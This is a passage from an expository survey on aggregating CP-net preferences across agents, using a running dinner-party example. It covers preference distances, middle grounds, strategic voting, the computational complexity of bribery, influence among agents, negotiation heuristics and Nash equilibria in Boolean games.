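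Exact distances are much easier to compute if agents also state which features matter most to them, as in the voting method of Lang, Mengin and Xia. In *An Efficient Algorithm To Compute Distance Between Lexicographic Preference Trees*, Li and Kazimipour record each agent's order of importance in a tree, so that exactly one node decides each pair of outcomes. The algorithm takes a node from each tree and uses a formula to count the pairs of outcomes that the two nodes decide in opposite ways. It adds up these counts over the pairs of nodes, without listing the outcomes.

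This method works for Alice and Bob even though no order of the features suits both. Their nodes for Main conflict on one pair, and their nodes for Wine conflict on another. Alice's node for Main and Bob's node for Wine conflict on a third pair, mr and fw. This gives the correct distance of 3.

### Learning the distance

In *CPMetric*, Loreggia, Rossi and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to estimate the distance directly from the graphs and tables. For each size from three to seven binary features, they generated 1,000 random CP-nets and set aside 100 for testing. They used the exact distances between the other 900 as training data, and repeated this with ten different splits. Each size gave about 800,000 training examples, except three features, which allow too few different networks.

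The neural network estimated the scaled distance and, as a second task, placed it in one of ten equal intervals. The last column of the table shows the F-score on this second task, where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores about 0.19.

| Features | Mean error, CPMetric | Mean error, I-CPD | F-score, CPMetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.042 | 0.058 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.024 | 0.053 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.026 | 0.046 | 0.73 |
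| 6 | 0.026 | 0.041 | 0.72 |
| 7 | 0.025 | 0.037 | 0.69 |

CPMetric was also faster. With seven features, it took 0.14 milliseconds to decide which of two networks was closer to a third, compared with 4.65 for I-CPD. But its accuracy advantage shrank as the number of features grew, and on the interval task with seven features the two methods had almost the same average error.

Random networks are rarely very similar or very different, so most distances in the data lie in the middle of the range. When the researchers balanced the data across the range, the average error on the interval task roughly doubled, from 0.27 to 0.63 intervals for three features and from 0.25 to 0.50 for four. This is a serious weakness for a host looking for unusually similar guests.

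In its present form, the method is also unlikely to work for large networks. Its input has a cell for each feature and each combination of values of all the other features, which makes 448 cells for seven features and more than ten million for twenty. The input therefore loses the compactness that makes CP-nets useful.

### Between two agents

With a distance, we can also say precisely which networks lie between two others. The network of someone who always prefers meat to fish and white wine to red is exactly halfway between Alice's and Bob's, at distance 1.5 from each. It combines Alice's table for Main with Bob's for Wine. Its optimum, mw, is the second choice of both Alice and Bob. This network is also the exact reverse of Carol's, so a good compromise for two guests can be the worst possible one for a third.

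The halfway network contradicts Alice on one swap and Bob on another. George and Ozaki (2025), in *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements*, look for something more cautious, a set of statements that doesn't directly contradict anything either party has stated. They call a set of statements a middle ground if it meets five conditions:

1. The statements can all be true together, but they are not true under all possible preferences.
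2. If everything the parties have stated is compatible, the middle ground is equivalent to all of it together.
3. Each statement in the middle ground is compatible with every single statement of every party.
4. Each statement follows from what at least one party has stated.
5. No stronger set of statements meets the other four conditions.

Their example comes from the Moral Machine experiment, which asked people whom a car should save in an accident. One participant would rather save one adult and four children than two adults, three children and three dogs, while another has the opposite preference. George and Ozaki assume that saving more is never worse, and that each person compares the groups by the most important count first. A count can combine several features, such as all humans.

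The first participant must then also hold that, without the dogs, one adult and four children are at least as good as two adults and three children. The second can accept this, because she may count humans first and dogs second, which makes the two groups of five people equally good. The statement can therefore be part of a middle ground.

The second participant must prefer three adults, three children and three dogs to one adult and four children. The first participant can also concede this if she compares the number of humans first and then the number of children. This makes both statements true, so one middle ground can contain them.

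George and Ozaki use statements that compare whole alternatives rather than CP-nets, but their definition works for any logic, so we can apply it to the dinner. Suppose Alice and Bob each state their preferences on the four swaps. They contradict each other on two swaps, so those two are excluded. They agree that mr and fw are both better than fr, and each person's statements also imply mw ≻ fr.

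That leaves mr and fw. Alice's preference for mr follows only from two statements combined, as does Bob's preference for fw. The third condition applies only to single statements, so it permits both mr ≻ fw and fw ≻ mr. These can't both be true, so there are two middle grounds, one for each. George and Ozaki use a similar example to prove that this can happen. If Alice and Bob had written out their complete rankings, neither statement would be allowed and there would be only one middle ground. It seems undesirable that the result depends on how people word the same preferences. George and Ozaki leave open whether a stricter third condition would make the middle ground unique.

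Sometimes there is no middle ground between two views. Suppose one person thinks saving an adult alone is at least as good as saving an adult and a child, and another thinks saving the child alone is at least as good as saving both. If saving more people is never worse, the first person must give no weight to children and the second must give no weight to adults. Every non-trivial statement that follows from one view contradicts the other.

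Finding out whether a middle ground exists is easy if each person compares features one at a time, in order of importance. For each feature, a computer only needs to test two statements: that having everything except this feature is at least as good as having this feature alone, and that having everything except this feature is better than having nothing. George and Ozaki's algorithm can still take exponential time to write out the full middle ground.

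If people can add features together, checking even three statements for consistency can be hard. George and Ozaki show this with the subset sum problem, which asks whether some of a given list of numbers add up to a target. They create a feature for each number and one for the target. Two statements make an alternative with all the numbers exactly as good as an alternative with only the target, and the third makes the target feature matter. Someone can agree with all three statements only if she groups the target with numbers that add up to it, so checking consistency is NP-complete.

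Unlike a vote, a middle ground ignores how many people hold a view. Majorities of Alice, Bob and Carol decided all four swaps, but on every swap at least one guest disagrees with the others, so no swap can be part of their middle ground. Adding a hundred guests with Alice's tables would not change this. If the three guests wrote out every comparison that follows from their tables, they would have no middle ground.

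## Can someone manipulate, bribe or sway the result?

When Alice, Carol and Dan voted first on the main dish and then on the wine, they chose fish with white wine. Changing a single row of Carol's tables would change that result. If she voted for meat instead of fish, meat would win 2 to 1. Alice wants red wine with meat, so she and Carol would then outvote Dan and choose red.

Carol might vote for meat because she expects to gain by misreporting her preference, because an outsider has paid her, or because she is following Alice's example.

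### Looking ahead to the next vote

Carol prefers fish whatever the wine, so a vote for meat seems odd. But suppose she cares more about the wine than about the food and therefore prefers mr to fw, a pair that her tables leave open. She can then reason by backward induction, starting from the last vote:

1. If fish wins the first vote, Alice and Dan will choose white wine, and the dinner will be fw.
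2. If meat wins, Alice and Carol will choose red wine, and the dinner will be mr.
3. The first vote is therefore really a choice between fw and mr. Alice and Carol both prefer mr, so they vote for meat, and it wins.

Xia, Conitzer and Lang (2011), in *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue Domains and Multiple-Election Paradoxes*, analyze groups in which everyone reasons this way. They assume binary features, majority votes, and voters who know each other's complete rankings and the order of the votes. At every stage, voters can work out which two outcomes the vote will decide between, and voting for the one they prefer never leaves them worse off. The result is therefore unique when the number of voters is odd.

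This reasoning depends on whether Carol prefers mr or fw, which the CP-nets don't specify. Truthful voting gives fw either way, but strategic voting gives whichever she prefers. A host who has only the three CP-nets can run the truthful vote but can't predict the strategic one.

Strategic voting works like a knockout tournament between outcomes. Each outcome first meets the one that differs from it only in the last feature. The winners then meet in pairs that differ in the second-to-last feature, and so on. With twenty features, the overall winner faces only twenty other outcomes, and nearly all of the rest may be better than it.

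Xia and colleagues prove that this can happen. With p features, even the most satisfied voter may rank the winner only p/2 + 2 places from the bottom, rounded down. For twenty features this is 12th from the bottom, and it can happen in any group of at least 801 voters. In their construction, every voter prefers all but at most 210 of the other outcomes to the winner. At least one voter must rank the winner 12th from the bottom or higher, because a majority prefers it to each of the twenty outcomes it beat, so some voter must prefer it to more than half of them.

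Choosing a better order for the votes doesn't always help. Xia and colleagues construct a group of about two million voters who all rank the same outcome among their bottom 22, yet that outcome wins whatever the order. In some other groups, voting on four or more features, whoever sets the order can make any outcome win. These are worst cases, and we can't infer from the theorems how often real groups come close to them.

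### When truthful voting is safe

O-legality makes truthful sequential voting work well but gives little protection against strategic voting. Stronger conditions protect against it better. The table shows how low the most satisfied voter may rank the strategic winner with twenty binary features and enough voters.

| Preferences | Worst possible rank for the most satisfied voter |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 12th from the bottom |
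| O-legal | 12th to 15th from the bottom |
| Separable | 1,024th to 2,048th from the bottom |
| Earlier features always matter more | 262,144th from the top |

In the last two cases, strategic voters reach the same result as truthful ones. If everyone's preferences are separable, earlier results don't affect later votes, so voters gain nothing by misreporting on an early feature. Carol has an opportunity to manipulate because Alice's arrow from Main to Wine makes her wine preference depend on the main dish. If everyone cares most about the features that come first, each voter wants to win the current vote. If Carol cared more about the main dish than the wine, she would vote for fish.

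A vote that is safe from manipulation can still have a bad result. The neighbours would rather build nothing than all three projects, but their preferences are separable, so all three pass even if they vote strategically.

Xia and colleagues also found a less obvious safeguard, which is to hold the votes in reverse order. Suppose the host asks about the wine first. Everyone knows that Carol and Dan will choose fish afterwards, so the guests are in effect choosing a wine to go with fish. Alice and Dan vote for white, and the result is fw even if Carol would prefer mr. In general, if an order is suitable, strategic voting in the reverse order gives the same result as truthful voting in the original order. But voters must be able to predict each other's votes.

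Changing the voting rule doesn't solve the problem either. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if at least three outcomes can win and voters may have any ranking, the only rules under which nobody ever gains by misreporting are dictatorships. Xia and Conitzer (2010) prove a similar result for two or more features, assuming every outcome can win. It holds even if every voter's ranking fits an acyclic network and all the networks share an order of the features. If voters also care most about the earlier features, the safe rules are exactly those that decide each feature, given the earlier results, by a method that is itself safe from misreporting. Majority voting on binary features is one such rule that isn't a dictatorship.

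Voters may know less about each other than these results assume. *Convergence in Multi-Issue Iterative Voting under Uncertainty* (Kavner, Meir and colleagues, 2023) studies people who vote on all features at once and keep revising their votes based on what they think the others might do. The revisions can go on forever, but they are guaranteed to stop if the features are binary and the preferences are O-legal.

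### The price of a row

Suppose Carol doesn't want to vote strategically, but a butcher wants the guests to have meat with red wine. He can pay her to reverse her row for Main. He pays for only one row, but both the main course and the wine change, because Alice switches to red wine once meat has won.

Mattei, Pini and colleagues (2013), in *Bribery in voting with CP-nets*, study how hard it is to plan such bribes. The briber knows every network and wants a particular outcome to win without exceeding his budget. They consider five ways of setting the price:

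| Scheme | What the briber pays | Carol's row for Main |
|---|---|---|
| Per agent | one fee, however many rows change | 1 |
| Per flip | one unit for each reversed row | 1 |
| Per level | more for rows nearer the top of the graph | 1 |
| Any price | a separate price for each row | whatever she asks |
| Distance | the number of outcomes the agent ranked above her new favourite | 2 |

Under the per-level scheme, a row costs k + 1 − level, where k is the number of levels in the agent's network and features without parents are on level 1. Carol's network has one level, so each of her rows costs 1. Alice's has two, so her row for Main costs 2 and each of her rows for Wine costs 1. The distance in the table assumes that Carol cares more about the main dish, which gives the order fr ≻ fw ≻ mr ≻ mw. Agents can also have individual price factors. If Carol charged three times as much as Dan, the butcher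 could get the same dinner by paying Dan to reverse his row for Main.

Bribery here includes legal persuasion. In *On the Hardness of Bribery Variants in Voting with CP-Nets*, Dorn and Krüger (2014) give the example of a campaign that promotes other wines to people who always want a particular one with meat. A campaign manager would want such a campaign to be easy to plan, while a group that fears bribery would want it to be hard.

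### Which bribes are hard to plan

The answer depends on the voting rule. Besides sequential majority voting, the researchers consider plurality, veto and k-approval, which apply to complete outcomes. Under veto, agents vote against their worst outcome, and under k-approval they approve their top k. The table combines the results of Mattei and colleagues with those of Dorn and Krüger.

| Voting rule | Per agent | Per flip or level | Any price | Distance |
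|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential majority | NP-complete | polynomial | polynomial | unsolved |
| Plurality, veto, k-approval | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Sequential majority, weighted votes | NP-complete | polynomial without individual price factors, otherwise NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Plurality, veto, k-approval, weighted votes | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

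For unweighted k-approval, the result covers only O-legal profiles where k is a power of two. The results in the last row apply when the briber may change only certain features. For plurality and k-approval, they cover a briber limited to features without parents and a briber limited to features with parents. For veto, they cover only a briber limited to features with parents.

Sequential voting is easy to bribe when the briber pays per flip, because he can plan one feature at a time. He knows which values he wants for the earlier features, so only one row per agent matters for each feature. He buys the cheapest of these rows until he has a majority, then moves on to the next feature.

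When each agent charges a single fee, the briber can't treat the features separately. Suppose his preferred outcome is one vote short on each of six features, and he can afford only agents X, Y and Z. X opposes him on features 1, 2 and 3, Y on 4, 5 and 6, and Z on 1, 2, 4 and 5. Paying X and Y is enough. Z opposes him on the most features, but paying Z would be a waste, because he would still need X for feature 3 and Y for feature 6. With many agents and features, such overlaps make the problem NP-complete. Mattei, Pini and colleagues (2012) prove this in *Bribery in Voting Over Combinatorial Domains Is Easy* by reduction from the lobbying problem, in which a lobby can rewrite the ballots of k voters and wants to win every one of several referendums.

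Under plurality, an agent could switch to exponentially many outcomes, so Mattei and colleagues conjectured that the bribery problem would be hard for some per-level prices. Dorn and Krüger proved that it can be solved in polynomial time, because with n agents the briber needs to consider only each agent's n cheapest new favourites. If he caps the competitors' scores, the other n − 1 agents can't fill all n of these outcomes to the cap, so at least one is always available.

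To find an agent's n cheapest favourites, the method starts with the option of changing nothing. For each feature in turn, it copies every option on the list, adds that feature's change to the copies, and keeps only the n cheapest options overall. A standard network-flow algorithm then assigns one favourite to each agent at the lowest total cost, ensuring that no competitor gets more votes than the briber's outcome. The briber repeats this for each possible winning score from 1 to n.

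Weighted votes, such as those of shareholders, create a different difficulty. In Dorn and Krüger's proof for plurality, a rival outcome has twice the vote weight of the briber's outcome. The briber can't change the feature that would move the rival's supporters to his outcome, but he can move them to a third one. His outcome ties for first place only if he moves supporters holding exactly half of the rival's weight. Finding such a group is NP-complete, but hard only when the weights are extremely large. For 50 shareholders with up to 1,000 votes each, a standard method needs at most about 2.5 million steps.

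A briber may also want to avoid the suspicion that direct votes for his outcome would arouse. In what Dorn and Krüger call negative bribery, he can't pay anyone to make that outcome their favourite. This rules out paying Carol, whose favourite would become mr, but he can still pay Dan. Reversing Dan's row for Main makes mw Dan's favourite. Meat then wins with Dan's vote, and Alice and Carol choose red. This restriction leaves the table unchanged for unweighted votes but makes every case NP-complete for weighted votes.

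*Often harder than in the Constructive Case* (2015) reports that bribery is often harder to plan when the briber only wants to stop a particular outcome than when the briber wants to bring one about.

### When agents follow each other

Carol may vote for meat because Alice does, without being bribed. *Influencing and aggregating agents' preferences over combinatorial domains*, by Maudet, Pini and colleagues, adds statements such as "if Alice prefers meat, so do I" to an O-legal profile. The condition refers to another agent's preference, whereas a visible feature in a partial network is part of the outcome. Influence can also be negative, as when someone wants pasta only if Alice doesn't, and it can come from an earlier feature. If an influence conflicts with an agent's own table, the influence prevails.

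For each feature, the agents first state their own preferences. Then they all revise them at the same time, based on what the others said in the previous round, repeating this until nobody changes. If Carol follows Alice on the main dish, this takes one revision.

The process always settles if the influences contain no loops, for example when everyone follows a single guru. It can also settle when there are loops. Maudet and colleagues describe a family in which a man follows a king, and a woman and a child follow the man. The king gives up a "yes" if nobody else agrees with him, but never gives up a "no". Suppose he starts with "yes" and the others with "no". In the first round, he switches to "no" and the man switches to "yes". In the second, the man switches back and the woman and child switch to "yes". In the third, the woman and child switch back, and everyone agrees on "no".

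Two people who copy each other settle only if they already agree. Otherwise they swap opinions forever, even though either shared opinion would be stable. If we read the influence statements as rows of preference tables, the stable states are exactly the undominated outcomes, but the group may never reach one, as this pair shows.

Maudet and colleagues propose two ways to vote. With level aggregation, once the influences on a feature settle, the group takes a majority vote and uses the result when deciding the next feature. With final aggregation, each agent carries forward its own influenced choice, and the group votes only at the end. If Carol follows Alice on the main dish, both methods select mr. Without any influence, level aggregation is ordinary sequential voting and selects fw. Under final aggregation, still without influence, the guests' favourites are mr, fr and fw, which tie under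 plurality, so the tie-breaking rule decides.

The host also needs a rule for influences that never settle, and that rule can encourage misreporting. Maran, Maudet and colleagues, in *Modeling influence in multi-agent preference aggregation over combinatorial domains*, give an example that can be retold with five guests choosing between meat and fish:

- The first two guests copy each other. The first starts with meat and the second with fish.
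- The third guest always wants fish.
- The fourth copies the third and the fifth copies the fourth, but both start with meat.

The first two guests never settle on a dish. If the host then goes back to everyone's initial preferences, meat wins by 3 to 2. But if the second guest, who wants fish, pretends to want meat, the first two agree on meat at once, and the fourth and fifth switch to fish. Fish then wins by 3 to 2.

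Maran and colleagues state that using one of the states in the loop instead removes this incentive if no influence is negative. This seems to depend on how the host picks the state. If other guests copy one member of the pair, the majority can change from round to round, and a follower may be able to affect which round the host picks. Their result also covers only one feature at a time, so it doesn't rule out Carol voting for meat to get red wine.

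### Does influence make bribery harder?

Influence makes bribery cheaper, since paying a guru with ninety followers buys 91 votes. It can also make the cheapest bribery plan harder to find. Maran and colleagues assume that influence overrides bribes, so paying a follower has no effect.

The problem is NP-complete for both ways of voting when each agent has one fee. The proof uses a single feature. Each leader has three followers, but a follower can have several leaders and switches as soon as one of them does. The briber can pay k leaders and needs to reach 3k followers, so he has to find k leaders with no followers in common. Influence makes the problem harder here, because without it he could pay the cheapest opponents until he had a majority.

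However, the theorem is about groups in which each agent follows at most one other, while its proof uses followers with several leaders. If each follower has at most one leader, no follower is counted twice, and bribing a vote on a single feature is easy. With several features and level aggregation, the problem is still NP-complete, but only because bribery with a fee per agent is already NP-complete without influence.

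The bribery problem can be solved in polynomial time under level aggregation for several kinds of influence, if agents charge for each feature and all charge the same for a given feature. These kinds include gurus, pairs who copy each other, the king's family, and loop-free influence where each agent follows at most one other. The briber treats each such group as a single voter with a price and a number of votes. For example, the king's family has four votes and costs at most two payments.

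### How much protection does hardness give?

In 1989, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick suggested that people might vote honestly if finding a successful misreport took too much computation. NP-hardness is weak protection because it implies only that some cases are hard. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) points out that a group needs most cases to be hard, and several studies suggest that successful misreports are often easy to find when votes are chosen at random. *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2017) cites experiments in which Walsh found the single transferable vote easy to manipulate in practice, although it is one of the few rules for which finding a successful misreport is NP-complete even for one voter.

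Those studies concern ordinary elections, but there is similar evidence for the lobbying problem used to show that bribery is hard when each agent charges a fee. Bredereck et al. (2014), in *A Multivariate Complexity Analysis of Lobbying in Multiple Referenda*, prove that this problem is tractable when there are few referendums. A simple greedy method finds the best solution for up to four referendums, and it also did well on general cases in their experiments. *On Approximating Optimal Weighted Lobbying* describes the problem as probably intractable even when the lobby can influence only a few voters, but this refers to how the work grows with the size of the problem. There are only 161,700 ways to choose three voters out of 100, and a computer can try them all. Any plan within the briber's budget is also good enough, even if it isn't the cheapest.

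Computational hardness does not protect small groups from manipulation. With two binary features, Carol has only twelve acyclic networks to choose from, so she can check which one gives her the best dinner. Even with twenty features, working out the strategic result takes only about a million majority votes if the complete rankings are available.

Keeping the CP-nets secret may be a better defence, since both Carol and the butcher need to know how the others will vote. But partial information can be enough. *Learning How to Vote with Principles* (2024) describes experiments, again on ordinary elections, in which sufficiently large neural networks learned to manipulate every voting rule examined, given only the winner of each pairwise majority vote. Separable preferences protect against strategic voting even with full information, but they don't stop the butcher, who can still buy one row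 at a time.

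## What happens when agents bargain or act separately instead of voting?

Voting settles little between two people, because a majority of two must be unanimous. If Carol cancels, Alice and Bob agree only that the other three dinners are better than fish with red wine. They could bargain over those three, or each could decide one part of the meal. In the simplest versions, both approaches lead to meat with white wine, which is the second choice of both Alice and Bob and the worst dinner for Carol.

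### Bargaining without utilities

In automated negotiation, software agents bargain on behalf of their users. They usually take turns either accepting the latest offer or making another. A simple strategy is to offer your favourite outcome first and work down your list, accepting any offer that is at least as good as the next one you would make. For example, Alice offers mr and Bob replies with fw. Alice then offers mw, and Bob accepts because mw is also next on his list.

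Carol can't use this strategy because her tables don't determine whether fw or mr comes after fr. If she is about to offer fw and someone offers her mr, she doesn't know whether to accept. Most negotiation strategies also need a utility for every outcome, a number that measures how good it is. *Heuristics for using CP-nets in utility-based negotiation without knowing utilities* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2014) therefore estimates utilities from an acyclic CP-net.

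Their main method is the depth heuristic. The depth of an outcome is the length of the longest chain of improving flips that leads to it from the agent's worst outcome. Dividing by the depth of the best outcome gives a utility between 0 and 1:

U(x) = depth(x) / depth(best outcome)

For Carol, mw has a utility of 0, fw and mr have 0.5, and fr has 1. These estimates never contradict the network, and neither do the ranks that Haret and colleagues base on longest chains.

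But the estimates treat fw and mr as tied for Carol, although her CP-net doesn't determine how they compare. The method also counts every flip as one step, even if she cares much more about the wine than about the main dish.

Aydoğan and colleagues compare this method with five others:

- The depth level heuristic uses the share of outcomes that are no deeper than x. This gives the same order with different spacing, which matters if an agent rejects everything below a fixed utility.
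- The taxonomic heuristic assigns random utilities that respect dominance.
- The PageRank heuristic adapts a method for ranking web pages. An outcome scores well if improving flips lead to it from other outcomes that score well.
- The preferred outcomes heuristic lowers the utility of x for every outcome that dominates it, and lowers it more if that outcome is deep.
- The last heuristic averages the results of these four.

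### Testing the estimates

Ten students and academics described their preferences for a holiday with six features and 216 possible outcomes. Each gave a CP-net and a UCP-net, which is a CP-net with numbers in its tables that add up to an exact utility for each outcome. They found the numbers much harder to provide.

For each of the ten people, an agent negotiated using only estimated utilities, and the researchers then scored the agreement by the person's exact utilities. The opponents had randomly generated preferences and made random offers from the outcomes they valued at 0.6 or more. Each agent negotiated ten times with each of ten opponents, so each method was tested in 1,000 negotiations.

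| Utilities used | Average result | At least as good as with exact utilities | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.97 | – | 43 |
| Depth or depth level | 0.96 | 57.8% | 24 |
| Taxonomic | 0.95 | 57.5% | 40 |
| Preferred outcomes | 0.95 | 57.2% | 33 |
| Average of four | 0.95 | 56.5% | 38 |
| PageRank | 0.95 | 53.9% | 39 |
| Random, ignoring the network | 0.82 | 2.9% | – |

The taxonomic heuristic did almost as well as depth, although it assigns utilities partly at random. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from respecting the network rather than from guessing well about incomparable pairs.

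The depth heuristic probably reached agreements faster because it produces many ties. The best holidays had depths between 10 and 22, so the 216 outcomes had at most 23 different utilities. Once an agent had conceded to a certain depth, it accepted any outcome at that depth, whereas an agent with exact utilities might have kept rejecting some of them.

The results were worst for a person whose network had only one arrow. The average utility was 0.85 with the depth heuristic and 0.91 with exact utilities. This may be because networks with few arrows leave many pairs of outcomes incomparable.

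In a second test, agents planned a party with five features and 768 outcomes. All the agents had the same CP-net, which the researchers combined with three sets of exact utilities. The depth heuristic averaged 0.86, 0.88 and 0.94, compared with 0.88, 0.90 and 0.94 with exact utilities.

These tests were fairly easy, because the opponents made random offers and gave in after 500 rounds. An opponent who tried to exploit the agent's guesses might do better. The method also doesn't scale well, since it has to build a graph of all the outcomes.

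### When an order is enough

Some strong negotiation strategies don't need utilities. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa, 2025) extends a two-party strategy that needs only a complete ranking of the outcomes. A MiCRO agent makes the next offer in its ranking only if it hasn't made more distinct offers than its opponent. Otherwise it repeats an earlier offer.

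When an agent has several opponents, it compares itself with the one who has conceded least. If it matched the most generous opponent instead, a stubborn third party could wait while the others conceded to each other. Accepting an offer also counts as a concession, because otherwise the negotiation could stall.

MiCRO outperformed the winners of the 2015, 2017 and 2018 editions of an international negotiation competition. Its inventors see it as a test of other strategies and of the competition's negotiation problems, which they suspect are too simple. But its success suggests that a CP-net is limited in bargaining mainly by its incomplete order, more than by its lack of numbers.

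Carol's missing comparison between fw and mr can determine the outcome of the negotiation. Suppose all three guests use MiCRO, speak in the order Alice, Bob, Carol, and need unanimous agreement. They open with mr, fw and fr, respectively. Alice then offers mw, which Bob accepts and Carol rejects. Carol's next offer is either fw or mr, and Alice and Bob will accept either one, so if her software breaks the tie at random, that random choice determines the dinner.

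### Bargaining directly with networks

Li, Vo and Kowalczyk (2012), in *An Efficient Protocol for Negotiation over Combinatorial Domains with Incomplete Information*, avoid estimating utilities and rankings. Their agents negotiate as follows:

1. A random device puts the features in an order. The values of the first feature are the initial options.
2. For each option, each agent uses the forward sweep to find the best outcome it could still get. It then privately supports the option that allows the best of these outcomes. It can't support the same option twice.
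3. Once every agent has supported an option, that option splits into one new option for each value of the next feature.
4. The agents repeat this until they have all supported at least one complete outcome. They then look for changes that would benefit them all.

If Main comes first, Alice supports meat because it could lead to mr, and Bob supports fish because it could lead to fw. In the second round, each supports the other dish, so both options split. In the third round, Alice supports mr and Bob supports fw. In the fourth, both support mw.

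The agents never reveal their networks, and they often need to compare only a small share of the outcomes. Li and colleagues consider it rational for an agent to replace one outcome with another unless it strictly prefers the first, so an agent may accept an outcome that is incomparable to the first.

Accepting changes between outcomes that an agent can't compare keeps the negotiation moving, but several such changes can leave the agent worse off. Suppose an agent has three features with no arrows between them and always prefers 1 to 0. It can't compare 110 with 001, or 001 with 100, so it may accept a change from 110 to 001 and then from 001 to 100. It would then have exchanged 110 for 100, which is worse according to its own tables.

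### What numbers add

Robu and Klein (2025), in *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes in complex, interdependent issue negotiations*, take the opposite approach and store numbers. Their utility graphs have a number for each binary issue and for each group of issues that affect each other. With interactions only between pairs, the utility of an outcome is:

U(x) = Σᵢ aᵢxᵢ + Σᵢⱼ aᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

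For example, a buyer might value one item at 7 and another at 5, but both together at only 7, so the number for the pair is −5. A CP-net could record that she no longer wants the second item once she has the first, but not how much either is worth.

A mediator looks for the outcome with the highest total utility. To save work, it finds a few issues that link otherwise separate parts of the graph. For each combination of values for these issues, it can then optimise each part on its own. If every issue has two possible values and one issue links two groups of ten others, this takes 4,096 evaluations instead of about two million.

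How many queries the mediator saves depends on the structure of the graph. With 50 issues and 50 links, it needed about 61,000 queries on average when a few issues had most of the links, but about 807,000 when the links were random. Robu and Klein ran complete negotiations with up to 200 issues and estimated the effort needed for up to 2,000. All their tests involved two agents.

They also tested a mediator that could only ask which of two outcomes an agent preferred. It needed 4 to 5.5 times as many queries and found a set of Pareto-optimal outcomes rather than the outcome with the highest total utility. Even the smaller query counts are far too many for a person to answer, so the agents must already have detailed models of their users. Adding up utilities also requires a common scale for different people. Money is a natural scale for Robu and Klein's agents because they can pay each other,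 but dinner guests usually don't pay each other to agree on a meal.

### Each agent decides part of the outcome

Suppose the guests act separately instead of voting or bargaining. Alice chooses the main dish, Bob chooses the wine, and Carol chooses nothing. This is a game in which different agents control different features. A pure Nash equilibrium is an outcome in which no agent can get an outcome it prefers by changing only the features it controls. "Pure" means that nobody chooses at random.

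With acyclic networks, we only need to check single flips, because if an agent could do better by changing several of its features at once, a forward sweep through those features would find at least one improving flip.

Alice prefers meat whatever the wine, and Bob prefers white wine whatever the main dish, so the only equilibrium is meat with white wine (mw). Two of the three guests, Alice and Carol, would rather have meat with red wine (mr), but neither can change the wine. Bob and Carol would rather have fish with white wine (fw), but neither can change the main dish.

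The result depends on who controls what:

| Chooses Main | Chooses Wine | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Bob | mw |
| Bob | Alice | mr or fw |
| Alice | Carol | mr |
| Bob | Carol | mr |
| Carol | Alice | fw |
| Carol | Bob | fw |

Only the first arrangement produces a dinner that loses a majority vote to another dinner. Yet it seems the most natural way for Alice and Bob to share the decisions, since neither needs to know what the other will choose.

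### Equilibria as optimal outcomes

These equilibria are the optimal outcomes of a single CP-net, which we build by copying each feature's table from the agent who controls it. Alice's table for Main and Bob's table for Wine form the network halfway between theirs, and its optimum is mw. If they swap roles, we get the network of the diner who only wants the wine to match the food, which has two optimal outcomes, mr and fw.

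Apt, Rossi and Venable (2007), in *Comparing the notions of optimality in CP-nets, strategic games and soft constraints*, prove the general result that, when each player controls one feature, the optimal outcomes of a CP-net are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the corresponding game. An outcome is optimal if it has no improving flip, and every flip is a change of strategy by one player, so an outcome is optimal exactly when no player can do better by changing strategy alone.

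Methods for games therefore also work for CP-nets, and vice versa. For example, we can delete any value that is not the best in any row of its feature's table, remove the rows in other tables that have that value as a condition, and repeat. This never adds or removes an equilibrium. In an acyclic network, it leaves one value per feature, and together these values form the optimum.

Apt and colleagues apply this to people choosing between phone companies. Each person prefers the company that most of their contacts use, with ties going to the company with the lowest number. If no chain of influence loops back on itself, everyone ends up with company 1. People whom nobody influences choose it because of the tie-breaking rule, and everyone else then chooses it because their contacts do.

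The combined network is useful for finding equilibria but can misrepresent what the players want. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two prisoners does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. The combined network therefore has no arrows, and its optimum is mutual refusal. It also implies that mutual refusal dominates mutual cooperation, although both prisoners prefer mutual cooperation. This happens because each switch from cooperating to refusing benefits the prisoner who makes it, and the network doesn't include the harm to the other.

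Separate CP-nets don't capture the prisoner's dilemma either. Each prisoner prefers not to cooperate and prefers the other to cooperate. Mutual cooperation is therefore worse than mutual refusal on one feature and better on the other, so each prisoner's CP-net leaves the two outcomes incomparable.

### When does an equilibrium exist?

Bonzon, Lagasquie-Schiex and colleagues (2009), in *Compact preference representation and Boolean games*, study games in which each player can control several binary features and has a CP-net over all the features. If every player's CP-net is acyclic, a computer can quickly check whether an outcome is an equilibrium. If the combined network is also acyclic, there is exactly one equilibrium, and the forward sweep finds it.

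This is always true for O-legal profiles. The players take the features in a suitable order, and whoever controls each feature picks its best value given the earlier choices. The same is true if each player's preferences about its own features depend only on other features it controls. The first arrangement for Alice and Bob meets this second condition, although their profile isn't O-legal.

Other games may have no equilibrium. Suppose Alice chooses the wine and a guest chooses the main dish, and he wants fish with red wine and meat with white. If he chooses meat, Alice chooses red, so he switches to fish. She then switches to white, and he goes back to meat. Both networks are acyclic, but combining them gives the inconsistent network in which mr is better than itself.

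In ordinary game theory, both guests could choose at random, and the game would have a mixed equilibrium. *Complexity of mixed equilibria in Boolean games* (2017) points out that mixed equilibria are not defined for games with CP-nets, because CP-nets provide no way to compare gambles. From Alice's tables, we can infer that she prefers mr to mw and mw to fw, but not whether she would exchange mw for an even chance of mr or fw.

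Bonzon and colleagues prove that deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete, even for two players with acyclic networks. One way to see this is to reuse the pairs of features that made local Condorcet winners hard to find, with one player controlling the first feature of every pair and the other controlling the second. An equilibrium then exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

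The problem is even harder (Σ₂-complete) in games that look simpler, where each player has only a yes-or-no goal written as a logical formula. This is because checking whether a player can do better may take a long search. With an acyclic CP-net, the forward sweep finds a player's best reply quickly.

### Equilibria that everyone wants to leave

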